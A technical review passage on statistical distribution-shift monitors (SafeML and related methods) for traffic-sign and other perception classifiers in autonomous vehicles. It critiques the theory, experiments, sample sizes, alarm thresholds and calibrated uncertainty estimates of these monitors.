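A low p-value does not mean that the difference is large. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two large artificial datasets that differ only in one region. A classifier trained to guess which dataset a point came from was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than chance, yet the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁶. The more data a monitor collects, the smaller the differences it will call significant, including many that do not affect the classifier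 being monitored. The monitor can use the p-value to discard distances that are probably noise, but it needs the distance itself to judge how far conditions have moved.

### What the theory does and does not establish

The distance between operational and training data is useful for safety only if it is related to the classifier's errors. The 2020 SafeML paper gives a mathematical argument for this relationship, starting with a classifier that separates two classes using a threshold on a single feature.

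Suppose class A has mostly low values, class B has mostly high values, and the two are equally common. The classifier answers "A" up to a threshold *T* and "B" above it. It makes an error when a member of A lies above *T* or a member of B lies at or below it, so:

error = ½ × [1 − (*F*_A(*T*) − *F*_B(*T*))]

At the best threshold, the difference in the inner brackets is the largest gap between the two ECDFs. When the curves do not cross, this gap is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance *D*, and the error is ½ × (1 − *D*). For example, if class A is {2, 4, 6, 8, 10} and class B is {6, 8, 10, 12, 14}, *D* is 0.4 and the error is 30%. A threshold of 5 gives this error because it misclassifies only the 6, 8 and 10 of class A, which are three of the ten values.

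Aslansefat and colleagues derive the same relationship without the factor of one half. In the next equation, however, they drop the "1 −" and set the error approximately equal to the distance, which reverses the relationship. Classes that are far apart are easy to separate, so the error should fall as the distance between them grows.

Restoring the missing term would not fix the argument, because the formula concerns two different classes, while the monitor compares one class at two different times. The derivation does not connect the distance between last year's "60" signs and today's to the chance of misreading one.

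The formula can be used correctly in monitoring if A stands for the training data and B for the road data. It then gives the error of a separate classifier that guesses which of the two an image came from. Lu and colleagues train such a classifier on two sets of driving data and measure the difference between the sets by how much better it does than random guessing. A low error means that the road images are easy to distinguish from the training images, although the sign classifier may still read them correctly.

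Learning theory does contain a bound that connects a distance with the error on new data. It holds if the correct answer for any given image is the same on the road as in training:

road error ≤ training error + *TV*

Here *TV* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of images. SafeML does not measure it. In the paired-features example, every distance that SafeML would compute is zero, but *TV* is 0.8 because only one of the five combinations occurs in both samples. The bound also gives only the worst case, so the error may not have risen even when *TV* is large.

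### Harmless shifts and invisible harm

The worked example can illustrate both ways in which distance can fail to reflect error. Suppose a classifier correctly labels values above 5 as "high". All values in the shifted batch are above 5, so the classifier gets every one right, even though the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.4. Now suppose the operational data are the original values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, but the correct boundary has moved from 5 to 9. Every distance is zero, yet the classifier gets the 6 and the 8 wrong.

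Harmless shifts also occur in real data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables, found them in datasets on income and hospital readmissions. It concludes that a measure of difference is not a measure of harm, because it counts a shift towards easier cases as much as one towards harder cases. For example, if a traffic-sign classifier was trained mostly on images taken in rain, a move from rainy to dry roads could make signs easier to classify.

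Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, provide an example of the opposite problem. In a simulator, they trained a learning agent to control the traffic lights at an intersection in Orem, Utah, using real traffic counts from between 7 and 8 in the morning. They measured how the shares of vehicles making each of eight movements, such as turning left from the north, differed from those in training. At first the distance seemed to predict performance well:

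| Time of day | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | Share of vehicles that got through | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am (training) | 0 | 98% | 74 s |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 89% | 221 s |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 70% | 315 s |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 66% | 635 s |

But the number of vehicles also changed during the day. When Tonguz and Taschin kept the shares constant and varied only the total from 2,000 to 7,000 vehicles per hour, the agent performed best near the training volume of about 4,000 and worse above and below it. The distance stayed at zero because the shares did not change. In a larger set of 91 simulated scenarios, increasing the distance by 0.02 lengthened travel time by 42%, while adding 500 vehicles per hour lengthened it by 76%. The distance helped predict performance, but the designers had not included traffic volume among the measured features, so the distance missed a cause that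 was at least as important.

A monitor could instead try to estimate directly how much a shift harms the model's accuracy. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, reproduce an observed shift on older data with known labels and measure the model's accuracy there. They distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data, since either can produce the same shift. For a sign classifier, engineers might add the measured amount of blur to labelled images and count the new errors. This tests the classifier itself on the observed change, but the result depends on how well they can imitate that change.

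*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes an algorithm, D3M, that is meant to react only to shifts that reduce accuracy. With enough training data, its false-alarm rate stays close to a level the user chooses, whatever the shift. Its chance of detecting a harmful shift also depends on how many samples it receives in operation.

### The first tests, 2020 to 2022

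The theory does not show that distance predicts error, so SafeML depends on experiments. In the 2020 XOR test, every ECDF distance greatly overestimated the linear classifier's accuracy. That accuracy fell to 51% in the worst run, while the lowest estimate, from the Wasserstein distance, was 76%.

The structure of the data may explain this failure. In XOR data, the class depends on the combination of two features, and each feature alone has about the same distribution in both classes. A distance computed on each feature separately can therefore stay small even when the classifier confuses the classes.

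The 2020 team also tried the Bhattacharyya distance, which follows more directly from their derivation than the ECDF distances do. Its accuracy estimates for the other four classifiers were about 50%, although their worst runs had reached between 97% and almost 100%. The ECDF distances gave much closer estimates, but this success was found by experiment, not derived mathematically.

The same paper reports strong correlations between the distances and the class numbers on the network-attack data, with p-values of zero. The class numbers are arbitrary labels, and renumbering the attacks would change the results, so these correlations are not evidence that distance predicts accuracy. The team also plotted distance against accuracy over 100 random splits of the data. The Kuiper and Wasserstein distances did well on both days of attacks that the paper presents, but on the second day their results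 varied a good deal from split to split.

SafeML II was the first version to work on traffic signs. Aslansefat and colleagues trained a network that classified about 98% of the GTSRB test images correctly, then examined class 3, the 60 km/h sign. The network classified 435 test images of this sign correctly and 15 incorrectly. The team mapped the Wasserstein distances for each pixel and colour. The largest differences were in the middle of the sign, where the digits are. The maps also showed differences in the background, which a p-value filter removed.

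The team set the buffer size to 15, the same as the number of misread images, and said it wanted to see how the method reacts to wrong decisions. If the buffer consisted of these 15 images, the test was much easier than real driving. At this error rate, 15 ordinary images of a 60 sign would include an average of 0.5 misread images, and the vehicle would have no way to identify them.

They also estimated the classifier's accuracy on five safety-critical signs and compared the estimates with the true accuracy. The Wasserstein distance gave the best estimate for three of the five. For one of the other two, the "yield" sign, a simple statistical lower bound on accuracy did better. Five classes are too few to show which method is more reliable.

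SafeML II gives two conflicting versions of its acceptance rule. In the workflow description, the system correctly accepts the classifier's answer when confidence is above a threshold. In the results section, the answer is "accepted and trusted if the distance measure is higher than the predefined threshold", which is backwards, probably because distance was confused with confidence. A monitor implemented from the second version would trust the classifier in thick fog and reject it in familiar conditions.

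Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, moved from signs to the objects a self-driving car meets in a city. They cut out labelled objects from nuImages, a public collection of 93,000 street scenes. The objects belong to 23 classes, such as pedestrians, vehicles and barriers. Their network had a mean accuracy of 91% on the test images, with 76% for barriers and 98% for the best class. For each class, they computed all five distances between the training and test images and plotted them next to the accuracy.

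Bergler and colleagues conclude from these plots that distance and accuracy are correlated, but they give no correlation coefficient. The barrier class is consistent with this, since it has the lowest accuracy and a conspicuously large distance, which they attribute to the many types of barrier in that class. But in one sentence of the discussion they seem to say that distances are greater where accuracy is better, which would be the opposite of what a monitor needs.

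The team did not change conditions between the training and test images, so the study compared easy classes with difficult ones. It therefore does not show whether the method can detect when the same class becomes more difficult, which a monitor has to do. The method was also too slow for real time, even on a workstation with two server processors and two graphics cards, partly because the network had to process images of different sizes one at a time.

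### Tests from 2024 to 2026

In later tests in 2024, Fraunhofer IESE changed the conditions by adding artificial noise, blur and weather to the GTSRB images and to photographs of people. All the distances were larger for the altered images than for the originals, which shows that the distances can detect strong image corruption. The institute did not compare them with the classifier's errors, so the test does not show whether a larger distance meant more mistakes.

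*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, a 2025 study of vehicles driving in a convoy, compared the colour values of each misread sign image with those of all training images of the predicted class, using the Wasserstein distance and a bootstrap p-value. In one case the classifier had read a 70 sign as 60, and in another an 80 as 120. All the p-values were zero to four decimal places, and the monitor flagged the images.

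In a larger table of ten cases, the monitor flagged all six misread signs but also two of the four that the classifier had read correctly. Both of those two cases involve a sign reading "80" and differ only in vehicle speed, so they may use the same image. Ten cases are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but there is reason to expect a high one. In the study, the colours of a misread image had a narrower distribution than those of the training images. But almost any single image has a narrower range of colours than thousands of images taken in different light, so the test might also flag most correctly read images.

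This study also states its rule inconsistently. Its formula, which is the version that makes sense, marks an image as unreliable if the p-value for any of the three colours is 0.01 or less. The explanation below the formula first requires a significant difference in all three colours, and describes a p-value above 0.01 as significant, but the next sentence requires a difference in only one colour.

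*Q-SafeML* (Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos, 2025) adapted the approach to machine learning on quantum computers and did report correlations with accuracy. The highest was 0.54 across four datasets, which was not statistically significant.

The most informative recent comparison of the distances comes from aerial photography. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three networks on one collection of aerial images and tested them on two others assembled by different teams. The shifts came from natural differences in location, camera and processing rather than from software filters. Every network lost accuracy. The smallest fell from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections, while the most robust fell from 99% to 91%.

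Almansour and Tonguz then applied several statistical tests to features from just before the networks' final layer, in groups of 16, 32 and 64 images. Larger groups generally made the shift easier to detect. With the smallest network, the Cramér-von Mises test in one program detected the shift reliably even with 16 images, while other tests needed more. But the same test could perform differently with another network or image collection, so the best distance for aerial images may not be the best for traffic signs. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also ran faster in one program than in another.

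Accuracy fell under all of these shifts, so the experiment could not show whether the tests would also raise an alarm for a harmless one. The detection rate was based only on groups of shifted images, so a test that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%. The timings left out the wait for enough images to arrive, which could be much longer than the calculation on a road with few signs.

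## Choosing the number of samples and the alarm threshold

Before a vehicle with a SafeML monitor goes on the road, its developers must choose how many samples make up an operational batch and how large a distance triggers an alarm. A larger batch gives a less noisy distance but takes longer to fill. The 2022 workflow by Farhad and colleagues includes a method for choosing both values.

### How many samples a comparison needs

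The developers use power analysis to choose the batch size. The power of a statistical test is the probability that it detects a real difference, and it grows with the number of samples and the size of the difference. The developers set the power they want and calculate how many samples they need to reach it.

They express the size of the difference as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by their common standard deviation. Suppose a brightness feature has a mean of 100 in the training data and 90 on the road, with a standard deviation of 20 in both. Then *d* is 0.5. For two groups of equal size, the required number is:

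*n* per group ≈ 2 × (*z* for significance + *z* for power)² / *d*²

The *z* values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5% significance and 0.84 for 80% power. With these values, detecting a *d* of 0.5 requires about 63 samples per group. Detecting half that difference requires about 250, because the formula divides by *d*². If the stored reference is much larger than the batch, it adds almost no noise to the comparison, and the batch needs only about half as many samples as the formula gives.

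Farhad and colleagues, working in the CARLA simulator, ran a power analysis for each of their three driver profiles. The largest required sample size was 91. They multiplied it by 1.3 as a margin and arrived at 120, which matched their batches of four seconds at 30 frames per second. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, 91 samples per group would be enough to detect an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of about 0.42.

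This may not be the right *d*, because the workflow calculates it from whatever difference happens to exist between the training and testing datasets. A safety engineer would rather start from the smallest shift that makes the classifier unacceptably inaccurate, such as a certain amount of blur, and calculate *d* for that shift.

The formula is also based only on means. In the earlier five-value example, the wider batch had the same mean as the training sample, so its *d* is zero, although its Kuiper distance was 0.4. A test of means would miss such a change however many samples it used, and the formula does not indicate how many samples an ECDF distance would need.

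### Estimating the number by resampling

In 2023, Farhad and colleagues replaced the formula with a simulation that makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. In each trial at a given batch size, the software draws one random batch of correctly classified samples and one of misclassified samples, and measures how far each lies from the TSS. The trial succeeds if only the misclassified batch's distance exceeds a critical value, set so that chance alone would rarely exceed it. The share of successful trials is the estimated power, and the team looked for the batch size at which this estimate reached 100%.

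They divided a significance level of 0.1 by the number of trials, which is called the Bonferroni correction. Without the correction, the critical value of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between a batch of *n* samples and a much larger reference is about 1.22/√*n*. This is 0.17 for a batch of 50 and 0.11 for one of 120, so larger batches can reveal smaller shifts.

The simulation gave 140 samples for the CARLA data and 50 for GTSRB. Farhad and colleagues take the similarity between the 140 and the 120 from 2022 as support for the new method. But the 120 already included the margin of 1.3. The formula alone had given 91, and 140 is about 54% more than that.

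They acknowledge that they have no formal proof, but note that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Anderson-Darling and Epps-Singleton tests all led to the same number of samples for GTSRB. Since all three tests ran on the same images, this is weak evidence that 50 samples would be enough elsewhere. The number needed depends on how much the misclassified samples differ from the TSS, so a milder shift than the one in the experiment would need a larger batch.

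### The distance covered while the batch fills

While the monitor collects a four-second batch, a car travels about 56 metres at 50 km/h and 133 metres at 120 km/h. It travels further during the calculation and the safety action. If fog begins partway through a batch, the earlier frames are still clear, and the statistical distance from the training data may stay below the threshold. The alarm is then delayed until the end of the next batch, which may come almost eight seconds after the fog began.

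A traffic-sign classifier takes much longer to fill a batch, because most frames contain no sign. Developers might require each batch to include fifty different speed-limit signs showing 60, so that the images aren't nearly identical. If the car passed one such sign every two kilometres, it would have to drive 100 kilometres to fill the batch.

### Consecutive frames repeat each other

Like the bootstrap in SafeML II, both power analyses treat the samples as independent, which consecutive video frames are not. The lag-one correlation *ρ* measures how strongly each value resembles the next. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), a study of text from language models, uses a standard formula for the number of independent samples that would carry the same information:

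effective *n* = *n* × (1 − *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*)

In that study, a correlation of 0.061 reduced the effective sample size by only about 11%. Consecutive video frames can be much more strongly correlated. If a feature has a lag-one correlation of 0.9, 120 frames estimate its mean about as precisely as six independent frames would. To match 120 independent frames, the car would have to record 2,280 frames, which would take 76 seconds, or more than a kilometre of driving at 50 km/h. Keeping only every tenth frame of the 120 would not help, because the remaining twelve would still have a correlation of about 0.35 and be equivalent to about six independent frames.

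Correlation also causes false alarms, because a critical value for 120 independent samples is too low for a batch equivalent to only six. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on data shuffled to remove any order in time. On two real data streams in their original order, the same thresholds gave false-alarm rates of 68% to 99%, mainly because the data drifted. Thresholds set on data in the original order removed these false alarms but left the detectors almost unable to detect their target errors.

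One remedy for correlation is to resample blocks of consecutive values instead of single values, so that the artificial batches are as repetitive as the real one. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) tested this on simulated series of 100 to 800 values. With 100 or 200 values, the p-values were reliable only when the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between neighbouring values was at most 0.25. For normally distributed data, a lag-one correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a tau of about 0.71, so four seconds of video with that correlation would be too short.

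Developers can avoid much of the theory by setting the alarm threshold from recorded drives in normal conditions. They cut each drive into four-second batches, keeping the original order, and measure each batch's distance from the TSS. They then set the threshold at the distance that only an acceptable share of the batches exceeds. They need many varied drives, because one long drive on one road amounts to only a few independent samples.

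### Sliding windows and running totals

A monitor can use a sliding window instead of waiting for a fresh batch each time. For instance, it can compare the latest 120 frames with the TSS every 30 frames. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) derives a limit on the delay for such a monitor. After an abrupt change that a full window can reveal, the alarm almost certainly comes within *w* + *s* − 2 samples, where *w* is the width of the window and *s* is the step between checks. For a 120-frame window, this limit is 148 frames (4.9 seconds) with steps of 30 frames, compared with 238 frames (7.9 seconds) with separate batches, where the step is 120 frames.

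Every check is another chance of a false alarm, so *Deciding When to Decide* divides the permitted false-alarm probability by the number of planned checks. An hour of driving contains 900 separate four-second batches, so a limit of 5% for the whole hour allows about 0.006% for each check. For a one-sided test, this raises the critical *z*-value from 1.64 to about 3.87, and the monitor needs about 3.6 times as many samples to keep 80% power.

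Sequential change detection reduces this conflict by adding up evidence over time. The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each batch with distance *D*, the software updates a running total *W*:

new *W* = max(0, old *W* + *D* − *ζ*)

The offset *ζ* lies between the usual distance in normal conditions and the distance expected after a change. Suppose normal batches have a distance of about 0.05, *ζ* is 0.08 and the alarm threshold for *W* is 0.2. In normal driving, *W* stays at zero. If fog raises the distance to 0.15, *W* grows by 0.07 per batch and passes the threshold on the third batch. A single odd batch at 0.15 raises *W* to 0.07, and the normal batches that follow bring it back to zero. Very thick fog with a distance of 0.35 sets off the alarm on the first batch.

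Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, applied CUSUM to real driving data to monitor software that predicts the paths of other road users. The vehicle can measure this software's errors moments later by comparing the predicted paths with the actual ones. The method measures how far each block of consecutive errors is from the errors on normal data and adds up these distances. Guo and Su tried block lengths of 25, 50, 75 and 100 and chose 50, because shorter blocks were noisier and longer ones delayed detection.

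They also give the mathematical reason for accumulating evidence. As the threshold for the running total rises, the limit on the detection delay grows in proportion, while the average time between false alarms grows at least exponentially. A slightly longer delay can therefore prevent many false alarms.

Guo and Su created shifts by displacing the recorded paths by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction errors. At the same average time to a false alarm, their method detected the change 15% to 35% sooner than the earlier methods they compared it with. The absolute delays are harder to interpret because some are about 17 time steps, which is less than one block of 50. The method would not work for a sign classifier, because the vehicle cannot measure the classifier's errors.

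A camera monitor can accumulate evidence over successive images. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested this in CARLA on an emergency braking system that estimates the distance to a stopped car. They trained the system with a rain setting between 0 and 20, then ran 200 episodes. The rain rose above 20 in 92 of them. For every frame, their monitor calculated how unusual the image was compared with a calibration set, and it combined these results across frames. One version used a sliding window of 5, 10 or 20 frames because, when frames resemble each other, a total over all frames would keep growing even in normal conditions.

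With each of the settings Cai and Koutsoukos report, the monitor detected all 92 episodes of heavy rain and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108. The average delay was between 12 and 21 frames, or up to about one second at 20 frames per second. At the initial speed of 90 to 100 km/h, the car travels 25 to 28 metres in one second. They chose the settings by searching for an average delay below 25 frames, apparently in the same episodes, so new episodes might give worse results. A later CARLA study, *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), combined a 20-frame window with CUSUM, and its detection delay was also about a second.

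Roadside objects can also disturb such monitors. In one normal episode, the monitor's network could not accurately reproduce a speed-limit sign, and the frames looked unusual until the car had passed it. The version with the sliding window reacted less strongly to the sign.

Some detectors can be slower to detect fog after a car has driven normally for hours. Conformal martingales, for example, are running scores that grow when unusual inputs accumulate and shrink when inputs are ordinary, so after a long normal drive the score may be so low that it takes a long time to rise again. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) restarts the score repeatedly, so that the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) measured the delay on artificially corrupted photographs after normal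 periods of different lengths, and nearly all the methods it tested kept their false-alarm rates below 5%. Conformal methods assume that the order of the normal data does not matter, which is not true of video.

Longer windows help little if individual frames contain only a weak signal. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to recognise when a lidar detector had missed an object in the road ahead, using the detector's internal values from one to eight frames, covering up to 3.5 seconds. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, the monitor also raised an alarm on 83% of the other frames when it used one frame and 77% when it used eight. The best version, which left out one of the detector's layers and used four frames, still had a false-alarm rate of 76%.

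Hodge and colleagues say monitors should cover several time spans, since a light can fail in an instant while other conditions change slowly. A vehicle could use a one-second window to detect sudden glare and a window of several days to detect gradual scratching of a lens.

### Setting the threshold from misclassified data

Farhad and colleagues start with a threshold equal to the mean distance between misclassified held-out samples and the TSS, then raise it in steps of 0.1 standard deviations. At each step they count true alarms, raised on batches the classifier got wrong, and false alarms, raised on batches it got mostly right. The developers choose the step with the best balance between the two.

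Farhad and colleagues tested this in CARLA with the three driver profiles. The safe profile stayed 30% below the speed limit, obeyed every sign and kept five metres from other cars. The moderate profile drove at the limit, ignored half of the signs and kept three metres. The dangerous profile drove 30% above the limit, ignored all signs and kept no minimum distance. The classifier labelled these driving styles, not traffic signs. They trained three kinds of classifier and used a nearest-neighbour model, which gives a new sample the label of the most similar training samples.

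For the moderate profile in the first simulated town, the paper reports a suitable threshold for every distance measure except Kolmogorov-Smirnov. For the dangerous profile, it describes the ratio of true to false alarms as "exceptionally worse". Results in two other towns were similar. The paper does not explain the difference, which is concerning because a monitor should work best when the situation is most dangerous.

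The rule's starting point is also questionable. On the whole test set, the nearest-neighbour model's correctly classified samples had a mean Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.019 from the TSS, and its misclassified samples had a mean of 0.083. A threshold of about 0.05 would lie between the two means, but the rule starts at the higher one. If the distances of bad batches spread evenly around that mean, about half of those batches would already go undetected, and a higher threshold would miss more of them.

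Small batches lie farther from the TSS by chance, so a high threshold makes more sense for them. A batch of 120 independent samples of a continuous feature has an average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of about 0.08 even if nothing has changed. In the first town, the initial threshold for this distance was 0.087, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Normal batches would therefore lie close to the threshold, which may be why the team found no good setting for Kolmogorov-Smirnov. Developers should measure the misclassified data in batches of the same size as the batches used on the road.

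The scoring made the task easier than real monitoring. Farhad and colleagues counted a batch as wrong only if the classifier got all 120 samples wrong, and as correct if it got 96 right, an accuracy of 0.8. They left out batches between these two values, but a car that drives into fog halfway through a batch will often produce one, with perhaps half of the answers right. The experiment therefore shows how the distances behave only in the two clearest cases, and not in the intermediate ones, where the threshold matters most.

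The limit of 0.8 would also be lenient for signs. It allows 24 wrong answers in a batch of 120, so at 30 frames per second the classifier could misread a sign for 0.8 seconds without the batch counting as wrong.

Farhad and colleagues had set the older thresholds by leaving one class of sign out of the training data. In 2023, they tested these thresholds on a different kind of error, using GTSRB images with artificial fog and frost. With the Cramér-von Mises distance, the monitor raised no alarms and missed 104 bad batches. With the Wasserstein distance, it missed none but rejected 517 batches, 353 of them wrongly. After the team tuned the thresholds again for the new task, the monitor still missed at least 100 bad batches with each distance. These results imply a different number of bad batches for different distances, so the counts are only approximate, but the older thresholds clearly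 did not carry over to the new task. In 2025, Dunn and colleagues still wrote that threshold tuning "remains a challenge".

### Choosing a threshold for an unknown threat

A threshold that developers tuned using missing classes may fail in fog, which is a different problem. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, examined how much it helps to know the future threat. They used three collections of small images, two of everyday objects and animals and one of photographed house numbers. They tested two neural networks and four monitors on each collection, for a total of 24 combinations. The monitors judged single images and had to reject the network's wrong answers and accept its correct ones.

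Dang and colleagues tested each combination against nine threats: three sets of images from unknown classes, three alterations (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three kinds of deliberate attack. They tuned the threshold on four sets of data: normal data alone, normal data plus the threat being tested, normal data plus the other eight threats, and normal data plus all nine. Normal data here includes the network's errors on ordinary images.

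They also compared two definitions of a good threshold. The first is the F1 score, which combines the share of errors that the monitor rejects with the share of rejections that are justified. In 116 of the first 864 experiments, the F1 score led to a threshold that rejected every image. The cause was the unequal number of correct and wrong answers in the tuning data, so the team balanced the two. The second definition is the geometric mean:

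*g* = √(share of errors rejected × share of correct answers accepted)

A monitor that rejects everything accepts no correct answers, so its *g* is zero. With both definitions, the study comprised 1,728 experiments.

Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the threat that later occurred. Developers rarely know that threat in advance, and without this knowledge the best choice was to tune on normal data alone with the geometric mean. Adding the eight other threats to the tuning data did not help. With those eight included, also adding the threat that later occurred made no significant difference, because its images were a small part of the mixture.

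One example shows how much the choice matters. The network classified everyday objects, and the threat was an attack that changes the pixels slightly. The monitor and its scores were the same in every row, and only the threshold differed:

| Data used to tune the threshold | Errors rejected | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data | 91% | 68% |
| Normal data and this attack | 88% | 71% |
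| Normal data and eight other threats | 61% | 84% |

The eight other threats included strange-looking images that the network still classified correctly. The tuning procedure raised the threshold to avoid rejecting these images, and the monitor then missed 39% of the errors. Dang and colleagues picked this example because the differences were large, so their size is not typical.

Their images were small and did not come from driving, and they tested neither SafeML nor batches. But the same problem arises when developers tune a batch monitor with artificial fog, because the threshold may suit fog but not a dirty lens. Dang and colleagues suggest that a narrower group of related threats might work better, but they have not tested this.

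Another common rule sets the threshold without regard to threats, so that the monitor accepts 95% of the correct answers. In the 2024 study, this rule raised fewer false alarms than a threshold tuned with the geometric mean, but it missed more errors and balanced the two less well. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), normal data are enough to set the false-alarm rate, but developers would also need examples of unfamiliar data to weigh false alarms against missed detections.

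A detector's false-alarm rate depends on which normal data is used to calibrate it. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), detectors calibrated on their training data raised 1.94 times as many false alarms as intended because the test data, though also considered normal, differed slightly from the training data.

### Different thresholds for different conditions

If no single threshold suits all conditions, a vehicle could switch between several. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested this with the confidence threshold of an object detector, above which the detector reports an object. Their aim was to miss no more than 20% of the objects in an average image. They chose the highest threshold that satisfied:

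*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.2

Here *n* is the number of labelled calibration images and *R* is the average share of objects missed in them. The extra term allows for chance. With 100 images, for example, *R* must not exceed 19.2%. The guarantee holds on average for new images from the same conditions.

With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of the objects at night. Separate thresholds for night scenes brought the misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false detections per image. In a smaller collection of bad-weather images, the detector missed 25% of the objects in fog when one threshold was used for all conditions. With separate thresholds, it missed fewer than 20% in fog, rain, snow and sand, with two to six false detections per image.

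Switching thresholds requires an estimate of the current conditions, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions. The night results also show that adjusting the threshold cannot make up for a detector whose scores hardly distinguish real objects from false ones. If reaching the target means accepting 100 false detections per image, it is better to improve the detector or use another sensor.

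Taylor and colleagues therefore propose to start from the costs. Let *λ* be the number of false alarms that the designers would accept to avoid one miss, and *p* the probability that a detected object is real. Keeping the object has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and dropping it has an expected cost of *λ* × *p*. Keeping it is the cheaper choice if:

*p* ≥ 1/(1 + *λ*)

The project is at an early stage, and the paper describes a plan for evaluating this rule. The same reasoning applies to a monitor, with *p* as the probability that the classifier's output is dangerously wrong. If the designers would accept 99 false alarms to avoid one such error, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever *p* is at least 1%. Yatbaz and colleagues also recommend choosing the threshold by how harmful missed errors are compared with false alarms. A statistical distance of 0.087 is not a probability, so before using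 it in this rule, the developers would have to find out how often the classifier is wrong at that distance.

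## Turning distance into a graded uncertainty estimate

A monitor with a fixed distance threshold applies the same limit beside a school as on an empty country road. A pedestrian detector may be equally unreliable in both places, but a missed pedestrian is more likely to lead to an accident near the school. Farhad and colleagues use this example to argue that the monitor should output a value between 0 and 1, which other software can compare with a limit that suits the place.

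Under the rule of Taylor and colleagues, the limit might be 1% near the school, where designers would accept 99 false alarms to avoid one dangerous error, and 10% on the country road, where they would accept only nine. An estimate of 5% would slow the car near the school but not on the country road. Developers could instead store two distance thresholds, but they would have to retune both for every component and distance measure, whereas a probability means the same thing for all of them.

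### From distance to expected error

Farhad and colleagues call their output the Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate (SCUE) and define uncertainty as the expected share of wrong answers. To relate this share to distance, they need calibration data from outside the training scope as well as inside it. For this data, they suggest either corrupting ordinary images with artificial fog or blur, or training the classifier without one class and then calibrating on all classes.

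The developers next build batches in which the share of unsuitable images rises step by step. With batches of 50 images and ten steps, the first batch might contain none, the second five, the third ten, and so on up to 50. For each batch, they record its distance from the training data and the classifier's error rate.

Farhad and colleagues describe mixing images from inside and outside the ODD in their text, but their pseudocode mixes correctly classified images with misclassified ones. This sets the error rate of each batch exactly, but it makes the batches unlike those on a real road. In fog, every image is foggy, including those the classifier reads correctly, whereas probably more than three quarters of the correctly classified images in the GTSRB calibration data were unaltered. Real fog that causes 20% errors may therefore lie farther from the training data than a calibration batch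 with 20% errors, in which case the SCUE would be too high.

The third step is to fit a curve through the pairs of distance *D* and error rate. For the ECDF distances, Farhad and colleagues found a quadratic sufficient:

*u*(*D*) = *a* × *D*² + *b* × *D* + *c*

The curve has to rise, since a larger distance should never lower the uncertainty. A quadratic changes direction at *D* = −*b*/(2*a*), so developers should check that this point lies outside the range of distances they use.

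For the Epps-Singleton statistic, a quadratic did not fit. Farhad and colleagues chose a logarithm, which climbs quickly at first and then flattens:

*u*(*D*) = *a* × ln(*D* + *b*) + *c*

They preferred the logarithm to an S-shaped curve because it gave more cautious estimates. It also explained 81% of the variance, compared with 62% for the S-shaped curve. They report a typical error of 0.33 for the logarithm, which is impossible if this figure and the 81% both refer to error rates between 0 and 1. Such rates have a variance of at most 0.25, so a curve that explains 81% of that variance has a typical error of at most 0.22.

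The last step caps the estimate at the smallest and largest distances in the calibration data:

- *u* = 0 if *D* < *D*min
- *u* = 1 if *D* > *D*max
- *u* = the value of the fitted curve otherwise

Equation 3 of the paper has its first inequality reversed, so it assigns 0 to distances above the minimum. A monitor programmed from it would report no uncertainty for any distance between the minimum and the maximum, then jump to 1. This would turn the graded estimate back into a pass-or-fail threshold, set extremely leniently. Farhad and colleagues describe the rule correctly in the accompanying text. Even in the correct version, 0 only means that the batch is as close to the training data as the closest calibration batch, and the classifier can still make mistakes.

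The calibration set contains equal numbers of good and bad batches, which distorts the estimates for normal driving. Suppose it holds ten error-free batches and ten with a 20% error rate at a distance of 0.10. The curve then gives an error rate of about 10%. If error-free batches at this distance are 100 times as common on the road as those with errors, the true average is only 0.2%.

### Results on traffic signs

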